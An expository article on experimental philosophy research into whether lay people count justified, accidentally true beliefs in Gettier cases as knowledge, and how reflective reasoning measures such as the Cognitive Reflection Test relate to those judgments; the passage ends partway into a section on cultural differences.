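# Reflective reasoning and lay judgments about Gettier cases: do people count accidentally true belief as knowledge?

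## Gettier cases and tests of reflective reasoning

A Gettier case is a short story about a person who has a true belief and good reasons for it, but is right only by luck. Edmund Gettier used two such stories in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) to argue against the view that knowledge is simply justified true belief, meaning true belief held for good reasons. Most philosophers agree with Gettier that the people in these stories lack knowledge, but lay people are divided. Since 2001, experimental philosophers, who study philosophical judgments with surveys and experiments, have put Gettier cases to thousands of people in many languages.

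One possible reason for the disagreement is that philosophers think harder about the stories. Perhaps people first think "yes, he knows" and change their answer to "no, he doesn't" when they reconsider. Psychologists have puzzles and questionnaires meant to measure how readily a person reconsiders a first answer, so researchers can compare people's scores on these tests with their answers about the stories.

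### Knowledge as justified true belief

The knowledge at issue is knowledge that something is the case, such as Susan's knowledge that Alyssa is a musician. (Knowing Alyssa personally is a different matter.) To analyse this sort of knowledge, on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), is to list conditions that are each necessary for it and together sufficient. The analysis that Gettier attacked comes to this, with S for a person and P for any statement:

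S knows that P if and only if

1. P is true,
2. S believes P, and
3. S has good enough reasons for that belief (the belief is "justified").

The words "if and only if" mean that the three conditions are together necessary and sufficient for knowledge. Gettier disputed only the claim that they are sufficient.

The truth condition is the least controversial. Nobody knows that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't one. When a team trails badly but wins in the final seconds, some people will sometimes say that the spectators "knew" it was going to lose. Most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, treat that as exaggeration. Truth also doesn't depend on whether anyone can find out, so a tossed coin has landed heads or tails even if nobody checks it.

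Belief here means having settled the question, which is more than thinking something likely. Some philosophers have questioned whether knowledge requires belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death and thinks he is guessing, though he once learned the date and still remembers it. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blake Myers-Schutz and Eric Schwitzgebel found evidence in 2013 that many ordinary speakers react as Radford did.

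Requiring justification for knowledge rules out lucky guesses. Suppose William flips a coin, feels certain for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right. His belief was true, but hardly anyone would call it knowledge, because nothing supported it. A belief is justified when the person's evidence properly supports it, even if the person has never argued for it. For example, almost everyone knows that five plus five is ten, but most people would not know how to defend it.

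### The ten coins

Gettier's argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false. It also assumes that justification carries over by deduction. If Smith is justified in believing one claim, sees that a second claim follows from it, and believes the second on that basis, then he is justified in believing the second too.

1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it. Smith has also counted the coins in Jones's pocket, ten minutes ago, and there were ten.
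2. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.
3. From this Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and believes it.
4. In fact Smith will get the job. And Smith, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket.

The belief in step 3 meets all three conditions of the analysis. It is true, because Smith will get the job and he has ten coins in his pocket. Smith believes it, and he is justified in believing it because it follows from something for which he has strong evidence. Yet he has no idea how many coins are in his own pocket, and those are the coins that make the belief true.

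Luck enters twice in step 4. First, the president's assurance turns out to be wrong, which is bad luck and would normally leave Smith with a false belief. Then Smith happens to have ten coins himself, which is good luck and makes the belief true after all. If he had nine, he would have the same reasons for his belief but would be mistaken. Dutilh Novaes (2022), in *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation*, diagnoses the problem as the lack of a substantive connection between what justifies the belief and what makes it true. A justified belief that is true by this kind of luck is an accidentally true belief.

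One way to avoid the counterexample is to give up the assumption that a false belief can be justified. Smith would then not be justified in thinking that Jones will get the job, and the counterexample would fail at step 2. But evidence that rules out all error is rare, so most of what people ordinarily claim to know would also be unjustified. Another early proposal was to keep the three conditions and add a fourth, that the person must not have inferred the belief from a falsehood. Smith fails this condition, but other cases involve no inference. James, sitting in a park, sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is looking at a perfect robot replica, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away from it. James simply trusts his eyes, and his belief is still only accidentally true.

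Dutilh Novaes credits the philosopher Linda Zagzebski with something close to a recipe for Gettier cases. One takes a justified belief that is false, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. Adding another condition to the analysis of knowledge does not help much, since one can start from a false belief that also meets that condition.

### The clock and the hospital

The ten-coins case is awkward to use in a survey because participants have to follow a deduction and keep track of what is in two men's pockets. Most of the studies instead use one of two simpler vignettes, which are short stories that participants read before answering.

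The clock case goes back to Bertrand Russell. Someone looks at a clock at three in the afternoon and, assuming it works, believes that it is three o'clock. The clock has stopped, but its hands happen to show three. The belief is true, and the person has the same grounds for it as anyone who reads the time off a clock. Looking at the same clock an hour later would have produced a false belief. Russell concluded that the person does not have knowledge.

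In the hospital case, the luck comes from a shared name. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017), in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, adapted it from earlier work by Jennifer Nagel and colleagues. Paul Jones is worried because it is ten at night and his wife Mary, who is usually home by six, is not answering her phone. He calls some local hospitals, and someone at University Hospital confirms that a patient named Mary Jones came in that evening after a car crash. The patient is a stranger with the same name, but Paul's wife had a heart attack as she was leaving work and is being treated at Metropolitan Hospital. So Paul's belief that his wife is in hospital is true, and he has good grounds for it, but the grounds concern another woman.

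Participants then answer a question such as "did he know whether or not his wife was hospitalized?" The wording matters because Paul also falsely believes that Mary is at University Hospital and that she was in a crash, and a participant thinking of those beliefs might answer "no" for a reason unrelated to luck. People also sometimes use "know" to mean only "feel certain", and Paul does feel certain. Machery and colleagues therefore also had participants choose between two descriptions of Paul, one in which he knew and one in which he only thought he knew. Between these two questions, participants rated how justified Paul was on a seven-point scale. The researchers excluded everyone who placed him on the unjustified side, because someone who thinks Paul had poor grounds can deny that he knew and still accept the justified-true-belief analysis.

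Researchers call the answer that Paul does not know "the Gettier intuition". This report uses "knowledge denial" instead, because "intuition" suggests an immediate answer, and the studies test, among other things, whether the answer is immediate.

### Dissent, and a disputed history

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary epistemologists nearly universally accept that the justified-true-belief analysis has counterexamples. Some still disagree, so a lay person who says in a survey that Paul knows is giving an answer that some philosophers would defend, not making an elementary mistake.

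Crispin Sartwell went furthest, arguing in papers of 1991 and 1992 that knowledge is merely true belief. If so, Smith and Paul both know, however good or bad their reasons, since both have true beliefs. Aikin (2010), in *'Knowledge is True Belief' Rebutted*, reconstructs Sartwell's main argument as a dilemma. If justification is valuable only as a means of reaching the truth, it is a test for knowledge and not part of what knowledge is. If it is valuable in its own right, anyone seeking knowledge has two goals, truth and justification, which can conflict, and Sartwell concluded that this would make knowledge an incoherent notion. Aikin replies persuasively to this last step that being a good sport means both playing well and playing by the rules, which can also conflict, but nobody thinks this makes the idea of a good sport incoherent. Aikin also imagines Carl, who loves the number three,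 bets his house on it at keno in full confidence, and wins. Sartwell's view has the uncomfortable consequence that Carl knew he would win.

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, grants that the person in a Gettier case seems not to know, but questions whether this is enough to refute the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. It once seemed obvious that whales were fish, and people gave this up when they found a better way of classifying animals. Weatherson would judge a theory of knowledge on four criteria: how few counterexamples it has, whether its consequences are acceptable, whether it picks out something theoretically significant, and how simple it is. The justified-true-belief analysis does badly on the first but, Weatherson argues, better than its rivals on the other three. Weatherson considers it possible, "although perhaps not likely", that this is enough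 to save the analysis.

Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, argues that there was no tradition of defining knowledge as justified true belief before Gettier, although textbooks commonly present one. The analysis is very hard to find before the middle of the twentieth century, and historians usually cite only Plato, Kant and Russell. Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, whose definitions Gettier quoted, did not claim to be reviving an old view. As late as 1960, Gilbert Ryle wrote in an encyclopedia that the traditional view took knowledge to be a state of mind that cannot be mistaken, whereas another encyclopedia article seven years later called justified true belief the traditional view.

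Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, reaches a similar result from textbooks, finding few attempts to define knowledge in nine English-language introductions to epistemology published between 1899 and 1959. Verhaegh traces the search for a definition to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. Many earlier authors did not regard knowledge as a kind of belief. Verhaegh quotes the historian Maria Rosa Antognazza, who thinks that many epistemologists before the twentieth century would have found it absurd to ask what turns belief into knowledge. Stories like Gettier's are much older than his paper. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot, and find water there under a rock.

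Less of this bears on the surveys than one might expect. On the older view that Dutant describes, a person knows only if the belief has some recognisable feature that no false belief could have. Smith's belief about the coins and Paul's belief about his wife both lack such a feature, so on this view too they do not know. But someone with standards that strict would also deny knowledge to a man who reads the time off a working clock. A researcher therefore learns little from a denial of knowledge unless comparable respondents grant knowledge in ordinary cases, where nothing has gone wrong.

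### Reflective reasoning and how researchers score it

Research on reflective reasoning uses "reflection" more narrowly than everyday English, where it can mean almost any sort of thinking. In Nick Byrd's review of the field, *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* (2021), reflection means stepping back from a first response and consciously reconsidering it. Byrd gives the example of a person asked for a donation. An amount comes to mind that feels right, and the person can either give it or stop to ask whether it is enough and whether they can afford it. Stopping to ask counts as reflection even if the person then gives the original amount. Reflection also differs from slow thinking, because a person can spend a long time on a question without ever doubting their first answer.

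The best-known measure of reflective reasoning is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of three short puzzles that Shane Frederick published in 2005. According to Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, a suitable puzzle draws people towards one particular wrong answer, but a moment's reflection is enough to get it right. In the most famous of the three, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball. Participants have to work out the price of the ball.

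The answer that leaps to mind is 10 cents. To check it, suppose that the ball does cost 10 cents. The bat costs a dollar more, so $1.10, and the two together come to $1.20, which is too much. For the right answer, let *x* be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, and

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10
2*x* = 0.10
*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The mathematics is easy. What trips people up is that $1.10 splits so neatly into a dollar and ten cents that they don't stop to check whether the difference between those two is a dollar. (It is 90 cents.)

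The other two puzzles work the same way. If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people answer 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is five minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, when did it cover half the lake? The tempting answer is day 24, but the correct answer is day 47. A participant gets one point for each correct answer, so scores run from 0 to 3. Later researchers have written longer versions and versions without arithmetic, partly because they disagree about how much the original puzzles measure reflection and how much skill with numbers.

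Other studies use self-report questionnaires. In the 18-item version of the Need for Cognition scale (NFC), which John Cacioppo and colleagues published in 1984, participants rate how well statements about effortful thinking describe them. Some statements express a liking for it, such as a preference for complex problems over simple ones, and others express a dislike. The researcher reverses the ratings on the statements of dislike and adds everything up, so a high total means that the person claims to enjoy thinking hard. The Rational-Experiential Inventory (REI) has a similar format but gives separate scores for relying on analysis and for relying on feelings and hunches, so a person can score high on both.

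When a paper reports that "reflective" people gave a certain answer, readers can easily overlook whether it measured reflection with puzzles or questionnaires. The CRT measures what people do when a wrong answer is tempting. On the NFC and the REI, people describe themselves, so there are no wrong answers, and someone who sincerely enjoys hard problems may still give the tempting wrong answer of 10 cents on the CRT. Machery and colleagues gave the CRT and the NFC to the same participants and analysed the scores separately. Byrd's 2022 study also kept test performance separate from self-reported preferences.

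### What the scores should predict

The clock case can look much like the bat-and-ball problem. The person's belief is true and came from a device that people rightly trust, so the answer "yes, she knows what time it is" comes easily. To answer "no", a reader has to go back over the story and notice that the stopped clock would have shown three o'clock whatever the time was. If lay people who say she knows have stopped at their first answer, they have made the same kind of mistake as people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

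The comparison is imperfect because anyone who doubts the 5-cent answer can check it by adding up the prices, while no such sum can check an answer about the clock. Philosophers have mostly had to rely on the judgments themselves. They often test theories against judgments about real or imagined situations, a practice known as the method of cases. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues recount in *On Second Thought* how experiments on those judgments have challenged this practice. A correlation between test scores and answers about Gettier cases would also not show which way the causation runs. Byrd raises both possibilities in *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, an episode of his podcast Upon Reflection: reflective thinking might lead people to the philosophers' answer, or studying thought experiments might make people better at the puzzles.

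Still, researchers can test the idea. If readers see at first glance that the person in the clock case doesn't know, CRT scores should make little difference to their answers. But if denying knowledge requires reflection, people who score higher should deny it more often.

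## Experiments that vary the story or the question

Lay answers to Gettier cases differ widely between experiments. Starmans and Friedman (2012), in *The folk conception of knowledge*, told 46 Americans about a man whose watch a burglar had swapped for an identical one, and 83% said he knew that there was a watch on his table. Turri (2013), in *A conspicuous art*, told 24 Americans about a man who had mistaken a painted mule for a zebra, in a building where someone happened to be hiding a real zebra. All 24 denied that he knew there was a zebra in the building. Both samples came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the gap, and most of it must come from the stories and the questions. To find out whether reflective people deny knowledge more often, we first need to know what else changes the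 answers.

### The swapped watch

Earlier researchers had mostly presented a Gettier case by itself. Starmans and Friedman objected that people who say the character lacks knowledge might be sceptics, and that people who say the character knows might say the same of anyone who feels sure. So Starmans and Friedman wrote closely matched versions of one story and gave each version to a different group of people.

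In the story, Peter leaves his book and his black plastic watch on the coffee table of his locked apartment and takes a shower. A burglar silently breaks in, takes the watch and leaves an identical one in its place. Participants chose whether Peter "really knows" or "only thinks" that there is a watch on the table. A comparison group answered about the book, which the burglar does not touch. In a third version, the burglar leaves a dollar bill in place of the watch, so Peter's belief is false. Of the 144 participants across the three versions, 88% of those asked about the book said that Peter knew, compared with 72% for the swapped watch and 11% for the missing watch. Peter feels equally sure in all three versions, so the low figure for the missing watch suggests that few participants took "knows" to mean "feels certain".

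Peter's case arguably involves only one stroke of luck, because the same burglar took the watch and replaced it. Starmans and Friedman therefore wrote a story about Katie, who leaves a blue Bic pen on her coffee table. One burglar takes it, and a second burglar absentmindedly leaves his own identical pen there. The experiment had 133 participants across four versions. Of those who read this version, 69% said that Katie knew there was a pen on the table, compared with 79% for the ordinary version and 14% when her belief was false. The researchers had also asked several comprehension questions, such as how the watch had got onto the table. Because these might have confused people, they ran the watch story again with only one of the questions, and this was the run in which 83% said that Peter knew.

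To test whether participants would count any true belief as knowledge, Starmans and Friedman told 51 people about Jane, who puts a $20 bill in the cash register of her bookstore and goes to make coffee. An employee swaps the bill for a newer one. When Jane had locked the register and been away for a few minutes, 70% said she knew there was a $20 bill in it, but only 25% did when she had left it wide open for half an hour. Starmans and Friedman concluded that the lay conception of knowledge is roughly justified true belief.

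The experiments support part of that conclusion, since most participants granted knowledge to Peter, Katie and Jane. But the luck may well have led some participants to deny that Peter knew. The 16-point gap between 72% and 88% narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), as a gap that size easily could with only about 50 people per version. On a score that combined each answer with the participant's confidence in it, the difference between the versions reached the usual threshold (*p* = 0.05).

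In a later British survey, reported in *Knowledge attribution, socioeconomic status, and education*, 72% of 132 respondents credited Peter with knowledge in the watch story, the same share as in the original study. However, 43% also credited him with knowledge in the false-belief version, compared with 11% in that study. Since so many people said that Peter "knows" something false, some of the 72% presumably meant only that he felt sure.

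### Evidence that only looks good

Starmans and Friedman did find Gettier cases in which most people denied knowledge. They attributed the difference to whether the person's evidence was "authentic" or only "apparent". Suppose a student sees a hologram of a professor sitting at her desk and concludes that the professor is in her office. The professor is there, but she is crouching under the desk. The hologram is only apparent evidence, because it seems to carry information about where she is but doesn't. Peter's evidence was authentic, because he really had put a watch on the table.

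To test this, the researchers gave 43 people two stories each, one with authentic evidence and one with apparent evidence. In one story, Corey reads the date 1936 on an old quarter and drops it into his piggy bank. His roommate later shakes the quarter out and takes it for bus fare, but another 1936 quarter, which Corey has never noticed, is still in the bank. In the authentic version, Corey reads the date correctly. In the apparent version, part of the date has rubbed off, and the coin is really from 1938. Overall, 67% said the character knew when the evidence was authentic, and 30% when it was apparent. The difference was larger for the first story each person read, at 76% against 14%.

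Starmans and Friedman offer a rough test, on which evidence is merely apparent if the person doesn't know something about it that would have stopped them from forming the belief. A stopped clock gives only apparent evidence, since nobody who knew it had stopped would rely on it. Paul's phone call to the hospital seems to as well. So Starmans and Friedman can accept that lay people deny knowledge in many of the best-known Gettier cases, but they dispute the reason. In their view, people object to the bad evidence, and luck that arrives later, as with Peter's watch, doesn't lead them to deny knowledge.

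Luck is hard to rule out as part of the explanation, though. If Corey's quarter is from 1938, his belief is true only because an old coin happens to be in the bank. Starmans and Friedman consider the possibility that people do refuse to count lucky beliefs as knowledge, but that people look for luck only in how the belief arose and overlook what happened afterwards. Lay people would then share a principle with philosophers but apply it less thoroughly, and reflection might correct this. Starmans and Friedman doubt this explanation because many participants said Peter had knowledge right after answering questions about who had put the watch on the table.

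### A follow-up question

Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They analysed answers from 208 Canadian undergraduates, who each read 16 short stories in random order. Eight were filler, and the other eight came in four types. The researchers rotated the types so that each plot appeared in all four across participants.

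In one story, Emma picks a necklace from a tray marked "Diamond Earrings and Pendants" and admires the diamond. The ordinary version ends there. In the Gettier version, a dishonest employee has replaced almost all the diamonds in the tray with fakes that Emma could not tell from real ones, but the one she picked happens to be real. In the false-belief version, hers is also a fake. The fourth version has no fakes but mentions that Emma could not tell a diamond from a fake by looking or touching. Nagel and colleagues call this a "skeptical pressure" case because it brings a possible error to mind even though nothing goes wrong.

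Participants answered the question "Does Emma know whether or not the stone is a diamond?" with yes, no or unclear. Those who said yes then had to choose between saying that Emma knows the stone is a diamond and saying that she feels like she knows but "doesn't actually know". This second question was meant to catch people who had used "know" loosely. The percentages below cover all the plots.

| Type of story | Denied knowledge at once | Denied it at the follow-up | Granted it both times |
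|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true belief | 14.4% | 10.3% | 75.3% |
| Possible error mentioned | 33.0% | 25.6% | 41.5% |
| Gettier case | 41.1% | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| False belief | 67.8% | 18.0% | 14.3% |

Participants attributed knowledge both times in only about a third of their responses to Gettier cases, less than half the rate for ordinary cases. They rated the beliefs in the Gettier cases as well justified, at 6.1 on average on a seven-point scale, so they did not simply regard the people who held them as careless.

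The row for possible error shows that mentioning that Emma couldn't recognise a fake reduced attributions of knowledge almost as much as surrounding her with fakes, although nothing about her situation was lucky or unusual. Nagel and colleagues suggest that once readers start thinking about a possible mistake, they judge Emma as if she should have been thinking about it too. If so, some denials of knowledge in Gettier cases may also come from a general worry about error, which a reader could have without noticing that the belief was true by luck.

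### Does the follow-up bias the answers?

The result is disputed mainly because, as the table shows, 59% of answers to the first question about the Gettier cases granted knowledge, and a majority denied it only once the follow-up answers were counted. Starmans and Friedman replied in the same journal that this method had biased people towards denial. Only participants who had said yes were asked the second question, so answers could change only from yes to no.

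In *Authentic Gettier Cases* (2013), Nagel and her co-authors replied that the question did not seem to be pushing anyone, because most people who reached the follow-up stood by their first answer. This argument is weak, since a biased question need not sway a majority. Comparing the rows of the table gives a better defence. Of the people who first granted knowledge, 12% took it back in ordinary cases, 40% in Gettier cases and 56% when the belief was false. If the question just pressured people to retreat, more of them should have done so in ordinary cases. Still, the phrase "doesn't actually know" could be more suggestive to someone who has just read a strange story, and these figures can't rule that out.

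Three teams used the same story about a car, so comparing their studies shows the effect of wording more directly. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published the story in 2001. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. He does not know that someone recently stole the Buick and Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Simon Cullen reran the study in 2010 with the original answer options and with plainer ones, and Nagel and colleagues included the story in their survey.

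| Study | Options offered | Said that Bob knew |
|---|---|---|
| Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (Western participants) | "really knows" or "only believes" | 26% |
| Cullen | "really knows" or "only believes" | 29% |
| Cullen | "knows" or "does not know" | 42% |
| Nagel and colleagues, first question | yes, no or unclear | 62% |
| Nagel and colleagues, after the follow-up | "knows" or "feels like he knows" | 41% |

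The share of participants who granted knowledge ranged from 26% to 62% for the same plot. The samples also differed, but Cullen's two figures suggest that the answer options alone shift the share by more than ten percentage points. Participants may take "really" to require certainty, and "only believes" offers them something plainly true of Bob. On this evidence, the follow-up lowered Nagel and colleagues' figure to about the level of Cullen's plain question, so the follow-up looks less distorting than Starmans and Friedman feared. But the table also strengthens Starmans and Friedman's case, because 72% of their participants said that Peter knew even though the question used "really knows", the wording that produced the fewest attributions of knowledge in the table.

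The two teams also disagreed about which stories count as having authentic evidence. Nagel and colleagues had included Emma's case because she never forms a false belief about her stone. Starmans and Friedman replied that they had meant only evidence that guarantees the belief is true when the person forms it. Nagel and colleagues objected that evidence this good already gives a person knowledge, so finding that people attribute knowledge on that basis would not be a discovery. The claim is informative only when time passes between the evidence and the question, as in Peter's case. He knows at first that there is a watch on the table, but then someone swaps the watch without his noticing. The remaining dispute is whether lay people think he still has that knowledge after the swap.

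The car story has this structure, and Nagel and colleagues cite it as evidence that people think knowledge does not survive. But none of the three teams had a matched version in which Jill still drives the Buick. Bob's evidence might also be weeks old, while Peter has been in the shower for a few minutes, and Jane's longer absence from an open register was enough to turn most people against her. (Nagel and colleagues' two papers even disagree about where the story came in their survey, at the end or at a random point.)

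### Telling the story in stages

Turri, a philosopher, suspected that lay people say Katie knows because they miss something in her story. Turri thought a Gettier case is easiest to follow when it presents the justified belief, the bad luck and the good luck as three separate steps. Katie's story presents all three in one paragraph, and the same two burglars cause both the bad luck and the good luck. When Turri gave this story to 28 new participants, 57% said that Katie knew, which is not reliably different from the original 69%.

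Turri then put each step on its own screen. Robert displays a rare 1804 silver dollar in his library, goes to greet his dinner guests, and tells them that there is an 1804 silver dollar in the library. On the second screen, a thief has already climbed through the window and taken it. On the third, we learn that a carpenter dropped another 1804 dollar into the mortar of the fireplace when the house was built, and it is still there. After each screen, participants said whether there was such a coin in the library. At the end, they chose between "really knows" and "only thinks he knows". In the comparison version, the coin fell off its stand onto the rug. Among the 52 participants in the two groups, 84% of those who read about the fallen coin said that Robert knew, compared with 11% of those who read about the theft. Giving another 21 people "only believes" as the alternative made little difference.

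The zebra story worked the same way, although its evidence was merely apparent from the start. Turri also split Katie's story into stages and moved the strokes of luck further apart. 44% said that Katie knew when an apprentice burglar left the replacement pen, and 24% said so when her husband came home after the burglary and put down his own pen.

In these experiments Turri changed the plots along with the presentation. A coin that nobody will ever see is a stranger replacement than a pen on a table, and readers may take Robert to be talking about his own coin, which is gone. Turri acknowledged that the changes were more than minimal and ran a stricter experiment with 149 people. In the story, Grace leaves a pen on her coffee table and takes a shower while construction traffic shakes the building. Depending on the version, the vibrations knock her pen to the floor, shake loose a second pen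 long hidden in the light fixture above the table, or both.

| What happens while Grace showers | Said that she knew there was a pen on the table |
|---|---|
| Nothing happens to the pen | 81% |
| Her pen falls to the floor | 16% |
| The hidden pen lands on the table beside hers | 76% |
| Both, told all at once | 48% |
| Both, told in stages | 29% |

The last two rows contain the same events, so comparing them shows the effect of telling the story in stages. The difference is in the direction Turri predicted, but with about 30 people in each group it could be chance (*p* = 0.21). The difference was significant on the score that includes confidence. The drop from 81% to 48%, which occurred without staging, is a clearer result. These readers responded to luck even though the evidence was authentic, contrary to what Starmans and Friedman's account would suggest.

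Turri concludes that staging guides people to judge the cases competently, but it might also lead them to a particular answer. The participants who read about the theft had to say that there was a coin in the library, then that there wasn't, then that there was. Those who read about the fallen coin could answer yes every time. Having just written "no" might make people more likely to say that Robert didn't know, whether or not the staging helped them understand the story. Turri also raises the possibility that staging works by making people more reflective, but these experiments can't show whether it does because Turri did not measure reflection.

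### When the danger comes to nothing

Emma's diamond is real and nobody touches it, so she is lucky only because she could easily have picked a fake. Katie's pen, however, disappears, and a different pen makes her belief true. John Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw proposed in *Knowledge and Luck* (2015) that lay people treat these two kinds of situation differently, and that this could explain why earlier results were mixed.

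Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, describe the first experiment by Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw, in which participants said whether Darrel knew the species of an animal or only believed he had it right. In the Gettier version, Darrel identifies the animal correctly, but it is the only one of its kind among many animals of another species that looks almost identical. In the ordinary version he is also correct, and there are no lookalikes. In a third version he is looking at a lookalike and gets it wrong. Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw found no significant difference between the Gettier and ordinary versions, which together had 98 participants. They did find that people granted knowledge less often than in an ordinary case when a replacement made the belief true. They concluded that a threat that does not materialize makes no significant difference to whether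 people see a judgment as knowledge.

Hall and colleagues repeated the Darrel experiment with a much larger sample of 4,724 participants in 19 countries and regions. Teams of psychology students collected much of the data. The researchers added two more stories in which the person could have picked out a lookalike, and had each participant judge more than one version. This time people granted knowledge more often in ordinary cases than in Gettier cases. The odds ratio was 1.86, meaning that the odds of granting knowledge (the number who granted it divided by the number who denied it) were 1.86 times as high in ordinary cases.

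An odds ratio of 1.86 sounds larger than it is. About 43% of the participants denied knowledge even in the ordinary cases, leaving 57% who granted it, at odds of 57 to 43, or roughly 1.3. Dividing by 1.86 gives odds of 0.7, which corresponds to about 41%. So the difference is on the order of 16 percentage points, and a sizeable minority still grants knowledge in the Gettier cases. (The researchers' own model is more elaborate than this sum.)

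The effect also varied between the stories. Darrel's produced the smallest, about the same size as in the 2015 experiment, where the odds ratio was 2.00. But that experiment had 98 participants and a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 5.21, so its data were compatible with either no effect or a large one. Buckwalter and Friedman argued in a published comment that the two studies had found basically the same thing. They have a point about the size of the effect, but the inference drawn in 2015, that a failed threat makes no difference, is not supported by the larger sample.

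Their broader idea, that the kind of luck matters, may still be right. All three stories in the replication involved lookalikes, so it did not compare them with replacement stories. People are also not always lenient about lookalike stories, and Emma's is an example.

### The hospital and the clock compared

*Gettier Was Framed!* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2018) found large differences between people's answers to the hospital and clock cases, although the two appear to match in both the evidence and the kind of luck involved. In each, someone relies on a source that turns out to be misleading, but the belief is true anyway. If the evidence or the kind of luck fully explained people's answers, the two cases should get similar ones.

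They first tested 350 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, who read the hospital case, then the false-belief version of Emma's story, then a clock case about a woman called Wanda. As in Machery and colleagues' 24-site survey, everyone answered both the plain question and the choice between knowing and only feeling like one knows, so people could switch from granting knowledge to denying it, or the reverse. On the plain question, 69% denied that Paul knew his wife was in hospital, but only 34% denied that Wanda knew the time. On the second question, these figures rose to 89% for Paul and 52% for Wanda.

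Either the story or the order could have caused this, because everyone read the clock case last, after the story about Emma's fake diamond. To separate the two possibilities, Machery and colleagues had 298 Americans each read one of the Gettier cases, either before or after Emma's story. A similar study of another 303 Americans replaced Emma's story with an ordinary case of knowledge, in which a man in a well-lit showroom sees that a table is red.

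| Study and question | Denied knowledge: hospital | Denied knowledge: clock |
|---|---|---|
| With Emma's story, plain question | 76.4% | 35.3% |
| With Emma's story, second question | 85.1% | 63.3% |
| With the red table, plain question | 74.3% | 43.4% |
| With the red table, second question | 79.9% | 69.2% |

The story made the larger difference, up to 41 points on the plain question. The distinction between authentic and apparent evidence can't explain this, since the evidence in both cases is merely apparent. Machery and colleagues suggest that the hospital case resembles a familiar situation in which someone believes a false report, while few people have dealt with a clock that stopped at exactly the right time. Or readers may pay more attention to Paul's false belief about which hospital his wife is in than to Wanda's false belief that the clock works. The second explanation seems more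 worrying for anyone who uses the hospital case, since readers would then have a reason other than luck for denying that Paul knows.

The order had a smaller effect. Among people who read a Gettier case first, 61.5% denied knowledge on the plain question, compared with 49.7% of those who had already read about Emma's fake diamond. The second question showed a similar drop, from 79% to 69%. Reading about the red table first produced no significant change. Machery and colleagues explain the effect by proposing that people compare each belief with a typical example of knowledge. Emma lacks knowledge because her belief is false, so her case makes truth seem especially important, and Wanda's belief is at least true. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the effect only just reached statistical significance on either question (*p* = 0.04 and 0.046). The gap between the hospital and the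 clock is much more secure because it appeared in both studies. Machery and colleagues draw a lesson for philosophical method, but the same figures also matter for interpreting surveys.

### What a single percentage can show

The result from a single case can refute a sweeping claim. Philosophers have often called it obvious that the person in a Gettier case does not know, but 72% of participants said that Peter knew, so it isn't obvious to everyone. Similarly, 24 people denied knowledge in the zebra case, so lay people don't treat every justified true belief as knowledge. But a single case can't show how many lay people agree with philosophers about Gettier cases in general, because agreement varies from case to case. When Machery and colleagues asked American participants the same plain question about two cases, about three quarters agreed with philosophers about Paul, and well under half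 about Wanda.

A better measure is how far the share of people who grant knowledge falls between a matched ordinary case and the Gettier case. In Starmans and Friedman's experiments it fell by 16 points for Peter's watch and 10 for Katie's pen. It fell by 33 points for Grace when Turri told her story all at once, by 40 across Nagel and colleagues' stories, and by 73 for Robert's coin. Some of the smaller drops, taken alone, could be due to chance, but all of these comparisons show a drop, and so does the replication of the Darrel experiment. Lay people are less willing to grant knowledge in Gettier cases than in ordinary ones, and how much less depends heavily on the story and on how the researchers tell it.

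The choice of case also limits what researchers can learn about reflection from a survey. When Machery and colleagues used the hospital case and the second question, between 80% and 89% of people denied knowledge. If nearly everyone gives the philosophers' answer, the most reflective participants can't give it much more often than the rest, so a researcher who finds no correlation learns little. The clock case with the plain question divides people far more evenly, which makes a difference between more and less reflective participants easier to detect.

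## Surveys comparing countries, social classes and philosophers with everyone else

When two groups read the same story and answer differently, the cause may be culture or schooling, but it may also be a translation or the way the researchers found their participants. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported a large cultural difference in 2001, which later researchers have mostly failed to replicate. Philosophers do seem to answer differently from other people, and comparing them with academics in other fields gives a rough test of whether reflective reasoning explains the difference.

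### Bob's car at Rutgers

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave their questionnaires to students at Rutgers University in New Jersey. The questionnaires included the story about Bob and Jill's stolen Buick, for which the students chose between "really knows" and "only believes". The researchers sorted the answers by ethnic background, using "Western" for Americans of European ancestry and "East Asian" for people of Chinese, Japanese or Korean background.

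| Group | Number of people | Said that Bob really knows |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 17 (26%) |
| East Asian | 23 | 13 (57%) |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 14 (61%) |

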